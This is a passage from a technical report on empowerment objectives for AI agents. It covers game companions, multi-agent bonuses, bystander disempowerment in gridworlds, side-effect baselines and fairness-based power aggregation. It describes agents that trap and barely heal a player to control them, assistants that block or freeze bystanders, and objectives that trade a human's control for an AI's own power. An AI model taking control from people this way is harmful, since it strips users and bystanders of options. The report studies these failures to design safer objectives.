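and it takes the action with the highest score. E_P is the player's empowerment, E_C is the companion's own, and E_T is the transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to what the player later senses. The α's are fixed weights. All three quantities are averages over what the player might do next, and the companion treats every possible move as equally likely.

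The player's term is meant to make the companion helpful, and the companion's own term is meant to keep it alive and able to act. The transfer term keeps the companion in a position to affect the player, which the researchers call "operational proximity". The companion doesn't have to be physically close to do this. For example, if it can unlock doors from a terminal, it may be more useful there than at the player's side.

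After some experimentation, Guckelsberger and colleagues set the weights to 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the companion and 0.3 for transfer. The transfer term measures the companion's power over the player's surroundings, so the companion and transfer terms together put half of the total weight on the companion's power.

### Three duties in a dungeon

The researchers wanted a companion that would protect the player, support them without getting in the way, and preserve itself so it could go on helping. They tested the rule in a simple dungeon game where characters take turns to step, shoot or wait. Each character senses its own position, direction and health, and any other characters within two squares. The companion looked two moves ahead.

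In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion is facing the enemy. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion kills the enemy, even if the enemy is no danger to the companion. It does so for any positive weight on the player's term, whatever the other weights are. The researchers say the companion would no longer protect the player if that weight were 0. This is a little surprising, because a dead player presumably can't sense anything the companion does, so the player's death should also lower the transfer term.

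The rescue worked only if the companion looked far enough ahead. Most game characters fight as well with one health point as with ten, so a wound doesn't lower their empowerment until death is a few moves away. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health declines. For example, a character that can step in four directions or stay put has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits on open ground if its steps always work, and 1 bit if they fail half the time and leave it in place. With this change, the companion also protected the player from injury.

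Another scene has two rooms joined by a corridor. The companion has few distinguishable moves in a corridor, so its own empowerment term alone would keep it in the middle of the first room while the player walked away. With the other weights at their defaults, the lowest transfer weight at which it follows the player is 0.3, which is also the default.

In an open room, each character's body limits the other's movement, so the terms for the player's and the companion's own empowerment would push the two apart, while the transfer term pulls them together. The companion ends up diagonally next to the player, where it blocks none of the player's four directions of movement.

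The agent also tended to flee from the player's line of fire, because its forecast treated the player as equally likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The researchers dealt with this by removing from the forecast any player action that would probably kill the agent. They think supportive behaviour requires some trust of this kind. The empowerment calculation can't supply that trust, so the designer has to add it as an assumption about the player.

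Finally, enemies threaten the player and the companion at the same time. If the player can survive a hit, the companion saves itself first, lets the player get hurt, and then kills the player's attacker. If the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself.

The researchers described what happened in these scenes but didn't score it, and they chose weights that worked in the same scenes. The scenes show that the rule can produce the behaviour of a good companion, but not how often it would in a game nobody had tuned it for.

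### Reversing the sign

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius gave the player's empowerment a negative weight in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018). Their default enemy had weights of 0.5 on its own empowerment, −0.5 on the player's and 0.1 on transfer. Armed with a ranged weapon, it stayed in its own half of an arena and shot the player only if the player entered it. With a weight of −1 on the player's empowerment and very little on its own, it left its half and hunted the player down.

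On a platform surrounded by lava, an enemy that could push the player shoved them into the lava and blocked every way back. When the researchers also let the enemy heal the player, it still pushed them in, but healed them just enough to prevent death and not enough to allow an escape. Keeping the player alive raised the enemy's own empowerment because it could control them, while the player had hardly any empowerment. When the researchers lowered the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, it let the player die. An AI system that keeps people alive may therefore be doing so to increase its own power.

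Like the other measures of influence, transfer empowerment doesn't distinguish help from harm. Its term had a positive weight for both this enemy and the companion. In another scene, the enemy could fire turrets at the player by stepping on triggers, and it waited between the triggers, where it could attack fastest.

A negative weight on someone's empowerment can be meant to help them. A teacher, for example, may forbid a technique for a while so that students master another. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues predict that a drawing program could display the canvas in shades of grey to make a painter practise without colour. They ran no experiments, and they concede that it may be hard for an agent to tell how long such a restriction should last.

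### A test with scores

*A quantitative study of interactions*, a master's thesis from Aalto University advised by Guckelsberger, tested these claims in 39,240 games on 120 maps with varying rules. The player was a program that used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. It shared the game with one of three versions of the coupled agent. The version meant to be hostile lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge.

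One possible reason is that someone with a goal needs particular options. Suppose a player has eight exits, and only one leads to the treasure. An enemy that closes six exits at random removes 2 bits of empowerment and has a three in four chance of blocking the way to the treasure. A companion that opens eight more exits adds 1 bit but doesn't help, because the player could already reach the treasure. If this is right, minimizing empowerment will harm people more reliably than maximizing it will help them. The thesis's experiments used one game and no human players, so a better-designed companion might still do well.

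### Rewarding agents for reacting to each other

Agents that learn a task together often come to rely on each other's habits, and they can fail when a partner changes. In 2020, van der Heiden and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a bonus to the ordinary task reward:

reward = task reward + empowerment in the next state

One version of the bonus was transfer empowerment, which is high when one agent reacts reliably to another. To estimate it, the researchers trained one neural network to produce varied test actions and another to guess each test action from the partner's response. More accurate guesses indicate that the partner's behaviour carries more information about the test actions. The researchers also trained the partner's policy to make the test actions easier to guess.

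With n agents there are n(n − 1) directed pairs, so 10 agents require 90 estimates and 100 agents require 9,900. For larger groups, van der Heiden and colleagues used joint empowerment instead, because the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Joint empowerment is an odd substitute for a measure of responsiveness, since two agents that each switch their own lamp on or off have a joint empowerment of 2 bits even if neither ever reacts to the other.

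The experiments test the bonuses on three kinds of task. In the first, a speaker that can't move sends symbols to guide a listener to a target landmark. The easy version has three landmarks and three symbols. The hard version has six landmarks, only five symbols, and obstacles that the listener can't see. In the second, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without being told who goes where. In the third, three simulated cars share a road. The baseline is MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together, and one comparison uses the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues.

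| Task and measure | Baseline | Social influence | Transfer empowerment | Joint empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy guidance: target reached | 92.0% | 88.0% | 91.1% | – |
| Hard guidance: target reached | 40.5% | 31.5% | 61.1% | – |
| Hard guidance: obstacles hit | 49.4% | 51.2% | 31.1% | – |
| Three landmarks: success | 80.5% | 61.9% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Three landmarks: collisions | 53.3% | 70.3% | 43.3% | 13.3% |
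| Cars at junctions: collisions | 12.7% | – | – | 5.6% |
| Cars among obstacles: collisions | 31.9% | – | – | 12.4% |

The bonuses made little difference on the easy task but a large difference on the harder tasks. Joint empowerment probably helped by keeping agents out of each other's way, because crowded agents have few distinguishable moves. Avoiding other agents is useful in traffic, but it isn't the same as reacting to a partner.

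This is early evidence, and a follow-up two years later weakened part of it. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) repeated the guidance task at three levels of difficulty, with three training runs for each method. At the easy level, transfer empowerment left the listener almost twice as far from the target on average as the baseline did (0.41 against 0.22), whereas in 2020 it had left the listener slightly closer. At the middle level the two were about equal. At the hard level transfer empowerment did better, with a distance of 0.44 against 0.52 and fewer than half as many obstacle hits. The social influence reward left the listener furthest away at every level, but that comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers built transfer empowerment on the centralized baseline and ran social influence on a decentralized one.

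In the follow-up, listeners trained with the bonus went in a different direction for each symbol and treated one symbol as an order to stop, whereas baseline listeners never chose to wait. The researchers describe the speaker's control of the listeners trained with the bonus as nearly perfect. It matters to people who has which role, because the bonus rewards obedience to the human if a human speaks and an AI system listens, but if the AI system speaks, it rewards situations in which the human does what the system signals. The 2020 experiment counted only the speaker's influence on the listener, but the general formula in the follow-up adds up influence in all directions.

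Both papers leave testing agents with partners they hadn't trained with to future work, although concern about changing partners motivated the bonus. In Shah and colleagues' 2026 work, the egoistic and altruistic agents each maximize only one agent's empowerment, so their objective contains no weights or transfer term. The linked pendulums didn't need a transfer term because the tendon always connected them, whereas the dungeon companion could wander out of reach.

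### What the weights decide

Salge and colleagues note that when agents each maximize their own empowerment, one can sometimes gain only at another's expense. A designer who combines the agents' empowerment in one objective decides how to resolve such conflicts by choosing how much weight to give each agent's empowerment.

With the companion's weights of 0.5 on the human's empowerment and 0.2 on its own, and the transfer term unchanged, an AI agent will reduce the human's empowerment by 1 bit whenever doing so raises its own by more than 2.5 bits. If it also gains influence over the human, a smaller gain is enough. One bit of its own empowerment and one bit of transfer empowerment are together worth 0.5, which offsets the human's lost bit. Information theory defines the bits for both the agent and the human, but it doesn't determine how many of one's bits should make up for one of the other's.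 Guckelsberger and colleagues see adjustable weights as an advantage because they let a game designer create different characters from the same rule. Adjustable weights are less attractive in an AI system that shares a house or a power grid with people.

The sum also sets no minimum on the human's empowerment. Suppose the human's only control is 1 bit over a lamp, and the AI system can gain 3 bits by taking over the switch. After weighting, the human's loss counts for 0.5 and the system's gain for 0.6, so the system takes the switch and leaves the human with no control. If the human had 5 bits, the system would have to gain more than 12.5 bits to justify taking them all, which means multiplying the number of outcomes it can bring about by roughly 5,800. The same weights may therefore stop protecting people as an AI system becomes more capable.

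The trade-off between the two agents' empowerment also depends on how the designer describes each agent's actions and sensors. Suppose the score weights a person's empowerment at 0.5 per bit and a robot's at 0.2. In an 8-metre corridor, the robot can let the person pass by parking in an alcove, where it can't move until the person has gone. The person would gain 2 bits, which adds 1.0 to the score. If the designer records the robot's position to the nearest metre, the robot has 8 distinguishable positions, or 3 bits. Losing them subtracts 0.6, so the robot parks. If the designer records the position to the nearest 10 centimetres, the robot has 80 positions, or 6.3 bits. Losing them subtracts 1.26, so the robot stays in the person's way, although neither the corridor nor the weights have changed. The finer description changes the robot's choice because it adds bits only where the robot can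 move. Adding the same number of bits in every situation would make no difference, because the rule only compares actions.

A large weight on an AI system's own empowerment would also give it a reason to keep away from people, which its designer might not intend. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that interacting with an agent one can't predict lowers one's own empowerment, so agents that maximize their own empowerment avoid collisions by keeping clear of each other. Because people are hard to predict, the system would in principle also have a reason to make them more predictable.

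Guckelsberger and colleagues doubted that their weights would suit every game, and they suggested either tuning the weights through automated play or ranking the terms. With tuning, someone would still have to choose what counts as playing well, and that choice would determine the weights. With ranking, the companion maximizes the player's empowerment first and uses transfer and its own empowerment only to break ties, so no gain in its own empowerment can offset a loss of the player's. But the companion would also give up all of its own empowerment to increase the player's by a thousandth of a bit, and the lower-ranked terms would rarely affect its choices when outcomes are noisy, because exact ties are then rare.

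The case for ranking rightly assumes that a companion has to survive in order to help. But if the companion could forecast the player's empowerment far enough ahead, the player's term would already include the value of keeping the companion in working order. The companion's own term looks like a substitute for that foresight, needed because the companion looks only two moves ahead. A more capable system should need the substitute less, so there seems to be little reason to weight its own empowerment separately. The coding assistant that stops when a programmer's next step is hard to predict already has no such term. Without that term, nothing the system gains for itself can offset a human's loss, but the designer still has to decide which human's empowerment counts.

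## When helping one person takes control from another

A manager's AI assistant looks after the calendar. Meeting rooms are scarce, so the assistant reserves the best ones early, including for meetings that may never happen. The manager can now meet almost anyone at any time, while the rest of the team struggles to find a room. Harming the team is not part of the assistant's objective, which covers only the manager's options and treats everyone else as part of the environment.

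Yang and colleagues use a case like this to introduce *bystander disempowerment*, where a *bystander* is someone whom an assistant affects while serving someone else. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the assistant had only one human to help, so the method didn't need to account for effects on others. Yang and colleagues add a second human, whom the assistant doesn't serve. They first posted the work in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*, and have since revised it and added a theorem.

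### Counting the bystander's loss

The measure starts from E_B(s), the bystander's effective empowerment over their next few actions in state s, which depends on how the assistant behaves. Because the assistant also influences which states come up, Yang and colleagues add up these values over a whole run:

J_B(π_A) = average over runs of [E_B(S₀) + γ·E_B(S₁) + γ²·E_B(S₂) + …]

Here π_A is the assistant's policy, S₀, S₁ and so on are the states the run passes through, and γ again gives later steps less weight. They call this total "rollout-averaged" empowerment, a rollout being one simulated run. The bystander's disempowerment is then

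D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

where π_ref is a *reference policy*, the assistant behaviour that serves as the standard of comparison. If D_B is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Summing empowerment over the run distinguishes brief interference from lasting damage. Suppose a bystander normally has 2 bits of empowerment at each of ten steps, and γ is close to 1. An assistant that stands in their way for one step and halves their empowerment lowers their total by about 1 bit. If it leaves a box that halves their empowerment for all ten steps, their total falls by about 10 bits.

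### When small trade-offs add up

An assistant sometimes harms the bystander by helping its user. Yang and colleagues call an action a *local trade-off* if it gives the user at least δ_U more bits than the reference policy would and gives the bystander at least δ_B fewer. Both differences include the action's effect on the rest of the run. Local trade-offs typically occur at a bottleneck, such as a corridor that both people need and the assistant can block.

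Their theorem concerns an assistant that takes such actions more often than the reference policy would in the same states. Let η be the expected number of extra times, with later ones counting for less, and let ε_out be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. The theorem states that the bystander loses overall whenever

η · δ_B > ε_out

For example, if the assistant takes four extra trade-off actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, and its other actions restore at most 1.5 bits in total, the bystander must end up with less. This condition doesn't depend on the user's gain, which only explains why an assistant trained to help the user would choose these actions.

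The accounting seems flawed because an action's loss includes the effects of whatever the assistant does afterwards, so the total can count one loss several times. Suppose the assistant opens a door that the reference assistant would have left shut, giving the bystander access to 5 bits. It then takes ten steps that help the user, and the last step takes 1 of those bits from the bystander. The reference assistant would have turned back at any point, so each of the ten steps has a loss of 1 bit under the definition. The total loss is 10 bits and the gain from opening the door is 4, so the theorem implies a net loss even though the bystander ends up 4 bits better off.

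One can repair the argument by calculating each action's loss as if the assistant returned to the reference policy immediately afterwards, provided that a given state is worth the same number of bits under both policies. Even then, the theorem establishes only that losses outweigh gains when they are larger, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

### Three agents on a grid

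*Disempower-Grid* is a set of small simulated worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander represent humans but, like the assistant, are programs. Each human earns a point for reaching their goal square, which then moves, and neither's points depend on the other's. The assistant doesn't observe either goal.

In the first version of the work, Yang and colleagues designed the maps by hand. In one map, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to pass through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box sideways, which blocked the hallway, and it never pulled the box back. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.

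The researchers then varied the positions of the goals and a key on this map, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box across. This result shows that the effect doesn't depend on a conflict between the two people's goals, but it provides little evidence of how common such hallways are.

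The revised work improves on this point by using 100 generated layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. Each layout is a 5 × 5 grid, and the empowerment calculation looks three steps ahead. Two kinds of assistant have bodies and can move only the boxes next to them. A third has no body and can move any box, and the fourth can also freeze the bystander temporarily. Yang and colleagues compared assistants that maximize the user's empowerment with assistants that try to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

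| Assistant | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Can move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 layouts, so chance alone could shift it by up to about ten percentage points. That could explain the difference between 31% and 27%, but the difference between 27% and 96% is far too large. The assistants in the last row had the same abilities, so the difference came from their objectives. Yang and colleagues conclude that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant might do less unintended harm. But the rates measure how often bystanders were harmed, not how many bits of empowerment they lost, so an objective that harms bystanders less often could still harm them more when it does.

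They describe four ways the bystander loses control. The assistant may stand on a goal square, build a bottleneck out of boxes, trap the bystander, or freeze them. The explanations given for this behavior are hypotheses.

Freezing is perhaps the easiest to explain, because an unpredictable bystander lowers the user's empowerment and may also get in the user's way. In the first version, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment used the freeze action more and more as training went on. The 96% under goal inference may have a similar cause. If freezing carries no penalty for the assistant and occasionally clears the user's route to a goal, the assistant has little reason ever to stop. An assistant that looks only at the user's options three steps ahead has no such reason to freeze a bystander who is too far away to affect those options.

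### Disempowered compared with what?

The reference policy in these experiments is an assistant that acts at random. The choice of reference policy matters a great deal. In the meeting-room example, suppose there are eight slots and a colleague is equally likely to choose any open one. The manager's assistant leaves four open, so the colleague has log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

| Reference | Open slots | Colleague's bits | Effect of the real assistant |
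|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does nothing, and the manager, who relies on it, books nothing either | 8 | 3 | Loss of 1 bit |
| The firm never installed an assistant, and the manager books by hand | 4 | 2 | None |
| The assistant books rooms at random | 2 | 1 | Gain of 1 bit |

Depending on the row, the same assistant harms the colleague, makes no difference, or helps. The first two rows are easy to confuse. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that deploying an agent that does nothing differs from never deploying one, because the agent's presence alone can change what happens.

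A random assistant isn't neutral on the grids either, because it sometimes pushes a box into someone's way and sometimes out of it. If a bystander starts behind a box, a random assistant will occasionally free them. By this standard, a trained assistant that leaves them there has disempowered them, although it did nothing to them and would have caused no loss compared with a passive assistant.

The choice of baseline also affects how an assistant behaves if a designer uses the measure to train it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) examines the same problem for side effects such as broken vases. Its agents lose reward for moving the world away from a baseline, and different baselines lead to different kinds of bad behaviour.

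If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one test world, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. An assistant that lost reward whenever a bystander had fewer options than at the start might likewise try to stop the bystander from signing a lease.

If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent had done nothing all along, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts the vase back because it would have broken without the agent. D_B allows something similar, since it is a total over the whole run. An assistant could give a bystander 3 bits early on and take 3 bits away later, and the total would show no loss, though a bystander who had come to rely on those options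 would probably consider it one.

Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, and to simulate what would follow so that delayed effects are included. Under this *stepwise* baseline, the agent has no bad incentive in either the sushi or the vase example. But Flo points out in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* that it also gives the agent no incentive to reverse unwanted effects it has already set in motion. In the hallway, the assistant would lose reward for pushing the box, but would then have no reason to pull it back, because doing nothing would leave the box where it is.

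### Reachable but out of one's control

Why measure a bystander's loss in bits at all, when measures of side effects already existed? Krakovna and colleagues use *reachability*. In its simplest form, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which an agent that starts in state x could ever get to state y. Their measure of damage is the average loss of reachability:

damage = average over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

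Yang and colleagues object that a state can remain reachable only because someone else brings it about. Suppose a bystander has a button that opens and closes a door. The assistant disconnects the button and puts the door on a timer, open one minute and shut the next, because this suits the user. Both states of the door are still certain to occur, so R is 1 for each before and after the change, and the damage is 0. But the bystander's empowerment over the door has fallen from 1 bit to 0, because they can no longer affect it.

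The objection is right about this door, but empowerment also misses some changes. If it is calculated over only three steps, it doesn't change when an assistant bricks up an exit four steps away. Reachability covers that exit because it allows any number of steps, so it would make sense to use both measures.

Yang and colleagues' program also departs from their definition. Under the definition, a bystander's bits depend on how the trained assistant responds to that person. The program instead estimates how much a person's first move reveals about a later state while everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random. This estimate reflects changes the assistant has already made, such as leaving a box in a hallway, but not how it would react to the person. An assistant that watched the bystander and closed whichever door they walked towards would leave them with no more control than the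 AI system that copied the human's lamp switch. The program could still count the bystander as having a choice of doors, because a random assistant would rarely close the right one in time. The published rates may therefore be too low for assistants that respond quickly to people.

Someone who always heads straight for a known goal has little effective empowerment, so an assistant could block every other route without reducing the figure. At least in the first version, the program avoids this problem by also testing the person with random moves of their own, so it would detect the loss of routes they weren't going to take.

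The bystander doesn't adapt to the trained assistant. In the first version, the user and the bystander learned to get around alongside a random assistant, and Yang and colleagues then froze their behaviour while the assistant learned. The random assistant is therefore both the baseline and the only assistant they had learned to act around. Harris and Suo's fixed human was at a similar disadvantage against a faster learner. Real colleagues would book rooms earlier, complain to the manager or get their own assistants. Some of these responses would restore their control, but others, such as a race to reserve every room, could leave everyone with less control. Yang and colleagues chose the simpler set-up to show that disempowerment can occur without strategic behaviour. Their results do show this, but the rates don't predict what would happen once people had time to react.

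### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize summed empowerment, which is the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. Yang and colleagues call this "joint" empowerment and credit it to van der Heiden and colleagues' work on coordination.

They tested it on the 106 variations of the hallway map in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these and didn't change significantly in the rest. (An appendix lists 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would make it 48%.) The rises were small, about 2% above the level with a random assistant. The researchers had expected the sum not to solve the problem, but concluded that it largely did.

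But the user's reward fell significantly compared with an assistant that served only the user, while the bystander's reward rose. An earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), described extensions of empowerment that let an assistant help one person without harming another. The intended setting was care work, where family members and caregivers share a home with the user. The later experiments suggest that avoiding harm to others can reduce how much the assistant helps the user.

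On the original hallway map, both the user and the bystander still did better with the summed objective than with a random assistant. The user did worse only in comparison with an assistant that ignored everyone else, and some of that assistant's usefulness may have come from taking control away from the bystander. It seems fair for the user to give up that part. The summed objective requires more than that, however, because it counts each bit of the bystander's empowerment as much as the user's. An assistant could spend its time widening the bystander's options when the bystander only needed it not to block the hallway.

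Maximising the sum can also cause harm. Suppose the assistant can free the user by pushing a box, which gives the user 2 bits and takes 1 from the bystander, or by stepping aside, which gives the user 2 bits and takes nothing. An assistant that serves only the user is indifferent between them. An assistant that maximises the sum steps aside, but if pushing the box is the only way to help, it pushes the box, even if the bystander loses the only bit they had. An inequality-averse total like the one *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes would give that last bit more weight.

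Another option is to maximize the user's empowerment while keeping D_B at or below 0. The user would give up less than when maximizing the sum, but the outcome would depend heavily on the choice of reference policy. If the reference were the random booking assistant, the manager's assistant could take two more of the colleague's four slots and still satisfy the condition.

All of these remedies require the assistant to know who the bystanders are and what each can do. Yang and colleagues warn that this may be unrealistic when there are several bystanders. On a grid, the program has a list of everyone's moves, but an office assistant with access to one manager's calendar may not know who else wanted the room.

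Existing assistants already affect people other than their users. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants built around one user. It identifies 118 distinct risks to users or other people, 94 of which had support from the study's own data. Some resemble the meeting-room case. For example, scheduling agents committed to plans before establishing when everyone was free. In another study, an assistant that collected information from colleagues risked adding to their work. Many of the other risks concerned privacy or confusion about who was speaking, which aren't losses of control in the same sense.

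The review can't show how common such problems are, because a study had to report a risk to be included, and about half of the studies were preprints. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risks. For group tasks, the only tested response helped assistants retrieve missing information from other participants. Chen and colleagues found no method shown to reliably turn several people's preferences into a workable and fair plan.

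## Adding up power across many people

An AI system that affects many people needs a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, an assistant without such a rule could harm a bystander. The simplest rule is to add up everyone's power in bits, but then a powerful person's gain can outweigh a weak person's loss of all their power. If one person goes from 3 bits to 5 while another loses their only bit, the total rises by 1. An AI system could instead maximize the *minimum*, the power of whoever has least. That protects the weakest person but ignores everyone else, so it makes no difference whether the others have 2 bits each or 20.

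Economists face the same problem with income. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) asks whether a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. *Replication invariance* is roughly the principle that copying everyone in a population the same number of times shouldn't change the verdict. The paper proves that anyone who answers no and accepts this principle must give the worst-off full priority, even when a tiny gain to them costs any number of others a great deal. *The tyranny puzzle in social preferences* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2015) describes the two positions as opposite forms of tyranny. An earlier questionnaire study, *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010), found that a majority of participants rejected both.

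In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham look for a total between these extremes. They had proposed similar formulas in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), mostly as design choices. In the 2026 paper, they try to derive the formulas from *axioms*, general requirements such as "it doesn't matter whose power it is". They start with one person and one goal, then combine goals, people, moments and possible futures, in that order.

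### How well a person could attain a goal

A *goal* here is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The AI system doesn't try to find out which goal a person actually has. It has a list of possible goals and a model of what the person would do if they had each one. The person's *goal-attainment capability* C for a goal is 1 in any state where the goal is attained. In other states it is

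C(s) = γ × average of C(s′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If everything ends without the goal being attained, C is 0. So C is the probability that the person would attain the goal, reduced for delay. The average takes in the person's own mistakes, the AI system's policy, and what other people might do given all the goals they might have.

This starting point comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we should judge how well off people are by what they can do and be. Unlike channel capacity, C refers to something a person might want.

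The axioms for C are fairly weak. For example, C may depend only on the probabilities of what happens next, and it must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach. Many formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for pragmatic reasons.

### From many goals to one person's power

A person's individual power is

I = log₂ of the sum over goals of C^ζ

where ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain, without delay, has log₂ k bits.

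Most of this formula follows from the axioms. Four of them require that only the C values matter and not the goals' names, that I rises with each C, that goals with the same C in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together, they imply that I depends on a sum with one term per goal. Another axiom requires that delaying every goal equally never changes a ranking, which makes each term a power of C. The logarithm comes from requiring that a person's power over two unconnected parts of life be the sum of their power over each. Someone with 4 attainable goals in one part and 8 in the other has 32 combinations, and taking logarithms turns 4 × 8 into 2 + 3 bits.

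Setting ζ above 1 is a value judgment, which Heitzig and Potham call a preference for reliability. It means that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes counts as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, because pure chance then lies as far below 0 bits as full control lies above it. The lamp from the start of this report, with "on" and "off" as the two possible goals, shows how this measure differs from channel capacity.

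| The lamp | Channel capacity | I, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the person | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Obeys nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Is stuck on | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Comes on at random | 0 bits | −1 bit |

The derivation seems to have a gap. The 2026 version requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so a person always has some goal with a C of exactly 1. No delay can lower that value, so the delay axiom never applies. The 2025 version requires only that every course of events eventually attain at least one goal. This weaker condition is probably enough to repair the proof, and it also allows I to fall below zero, as in the last row.

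### When more options mean less power

Channel capacity is based on the best possible use of a person's actions, whereas *I* is based on a model of what the person would really do. *Bounded rationality*, which means that people make mistakes and can't consider everything, can lower *I* without lowering capacity. If people never made mistakes and ζ were 1, *I* would be at least as large as the capacity in a single choice.

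A remote control to the universe, an example from *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, illustrates the gap. Suppose the remote has 1,024 buttons that each bring about a different outcome, which gives the holder 10 bits of channel capacity. If the holder doesn't know what any button does, they can only guess, so each goal has a C of 1/1,024 and I is −10 bits.

The same reasoning gives a best size for a menu. Suppose an AI system can offer any number k of options, each of which fulfils a different goal, and the person picks the one they want with probability

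e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 2, they are 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Channel capacity | I, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 7% | 6.64 bits | −1.05 bits |

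An assistant that maximizes capacity would offer as many options as it could, while one that maximizes I would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 6 for this person and 19 for someone with β = 3.

This advice depends on how the error rate changes as the menu grows. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also uses a model in which people err at a fixed rate. With a 10% error rate, I is log₂ k − 0.3, which keeps growing with k, so no menu size is best. A library with a good catalogue is probably closer to this second model, and an assistant that used the first model there would start removing books.

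### From one person to many

Present aggregate power P combines everyone's individual power at one moment:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

Each person contributes a penalty, 2^(−ξI), that shrinks as their power grows, at a rate set by the parameter ξ (xi). With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits of power contributes 1, a person with 1 bit contributes 1/2, and a person with 4 bits contributes 1/16. For two people with 3 bits and 1 bit, the penalties are 1/8 and 1/2, which sum to 0.625, so P = −log₂ 0.625 ≈ 0.68.

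| Two people's bits | Sum | Minimum | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 0 | −0.003 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 9 | 11 | 2 | 1.99 |

The sum is the same for the first three rows, and it is higher for 9 and 0 bits than for 2 and 2. The minimum is the same for the first row and the last. P has neither flaw, but when one person has 2 bits, P stays below 2 however much the other person gains.

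Much of the argument for this formula parallels the one for I. P may depend only on the individual powers, and it must rise with each of them. It must also be *anonymous*, meaning it stays the same if two people swap their power. Adding an imaginary all-powerful person must change nothing, so the most powerful people have almost no weight. The delay axiom requires the ranking of two situations to stay the same when all goals are delayed equally, which takes the same number of bits from everyone. Only three kinds of total meet this requirement: a plain sum of bits, a total that favours the strong, and the formula above.

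The proof uses the Pigou-Dalton principle from welfare economics to exclude the plain sum and the total that favours the strong. In its original form, the principle is that transferring income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Heitzig and Potham apply it to bits of power. They show that both totals could also be excluded by the axiom that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started out equally powerful. The axiom about the all-powerful person seems to be enough by itself, because adding such a person would make either total infinite. Anyone who prefers the plain sum therefore has to reject all three axioms. The axioms require ξ to be positive but don't otherwise determine it.

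### A person's last bit

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives a corollary about taking away someone's last binary choice. Suppose one person and k others each have 1 bit. Their penalties are 2^(−ξ) each, or (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) in total. If the first person falls to 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1. The others' penalties can shrink towards 0 but never disappear, so the new total is above 1 however much they gain. The loss therefore can't be made up if the old total was at most 1, which is the case when

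k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

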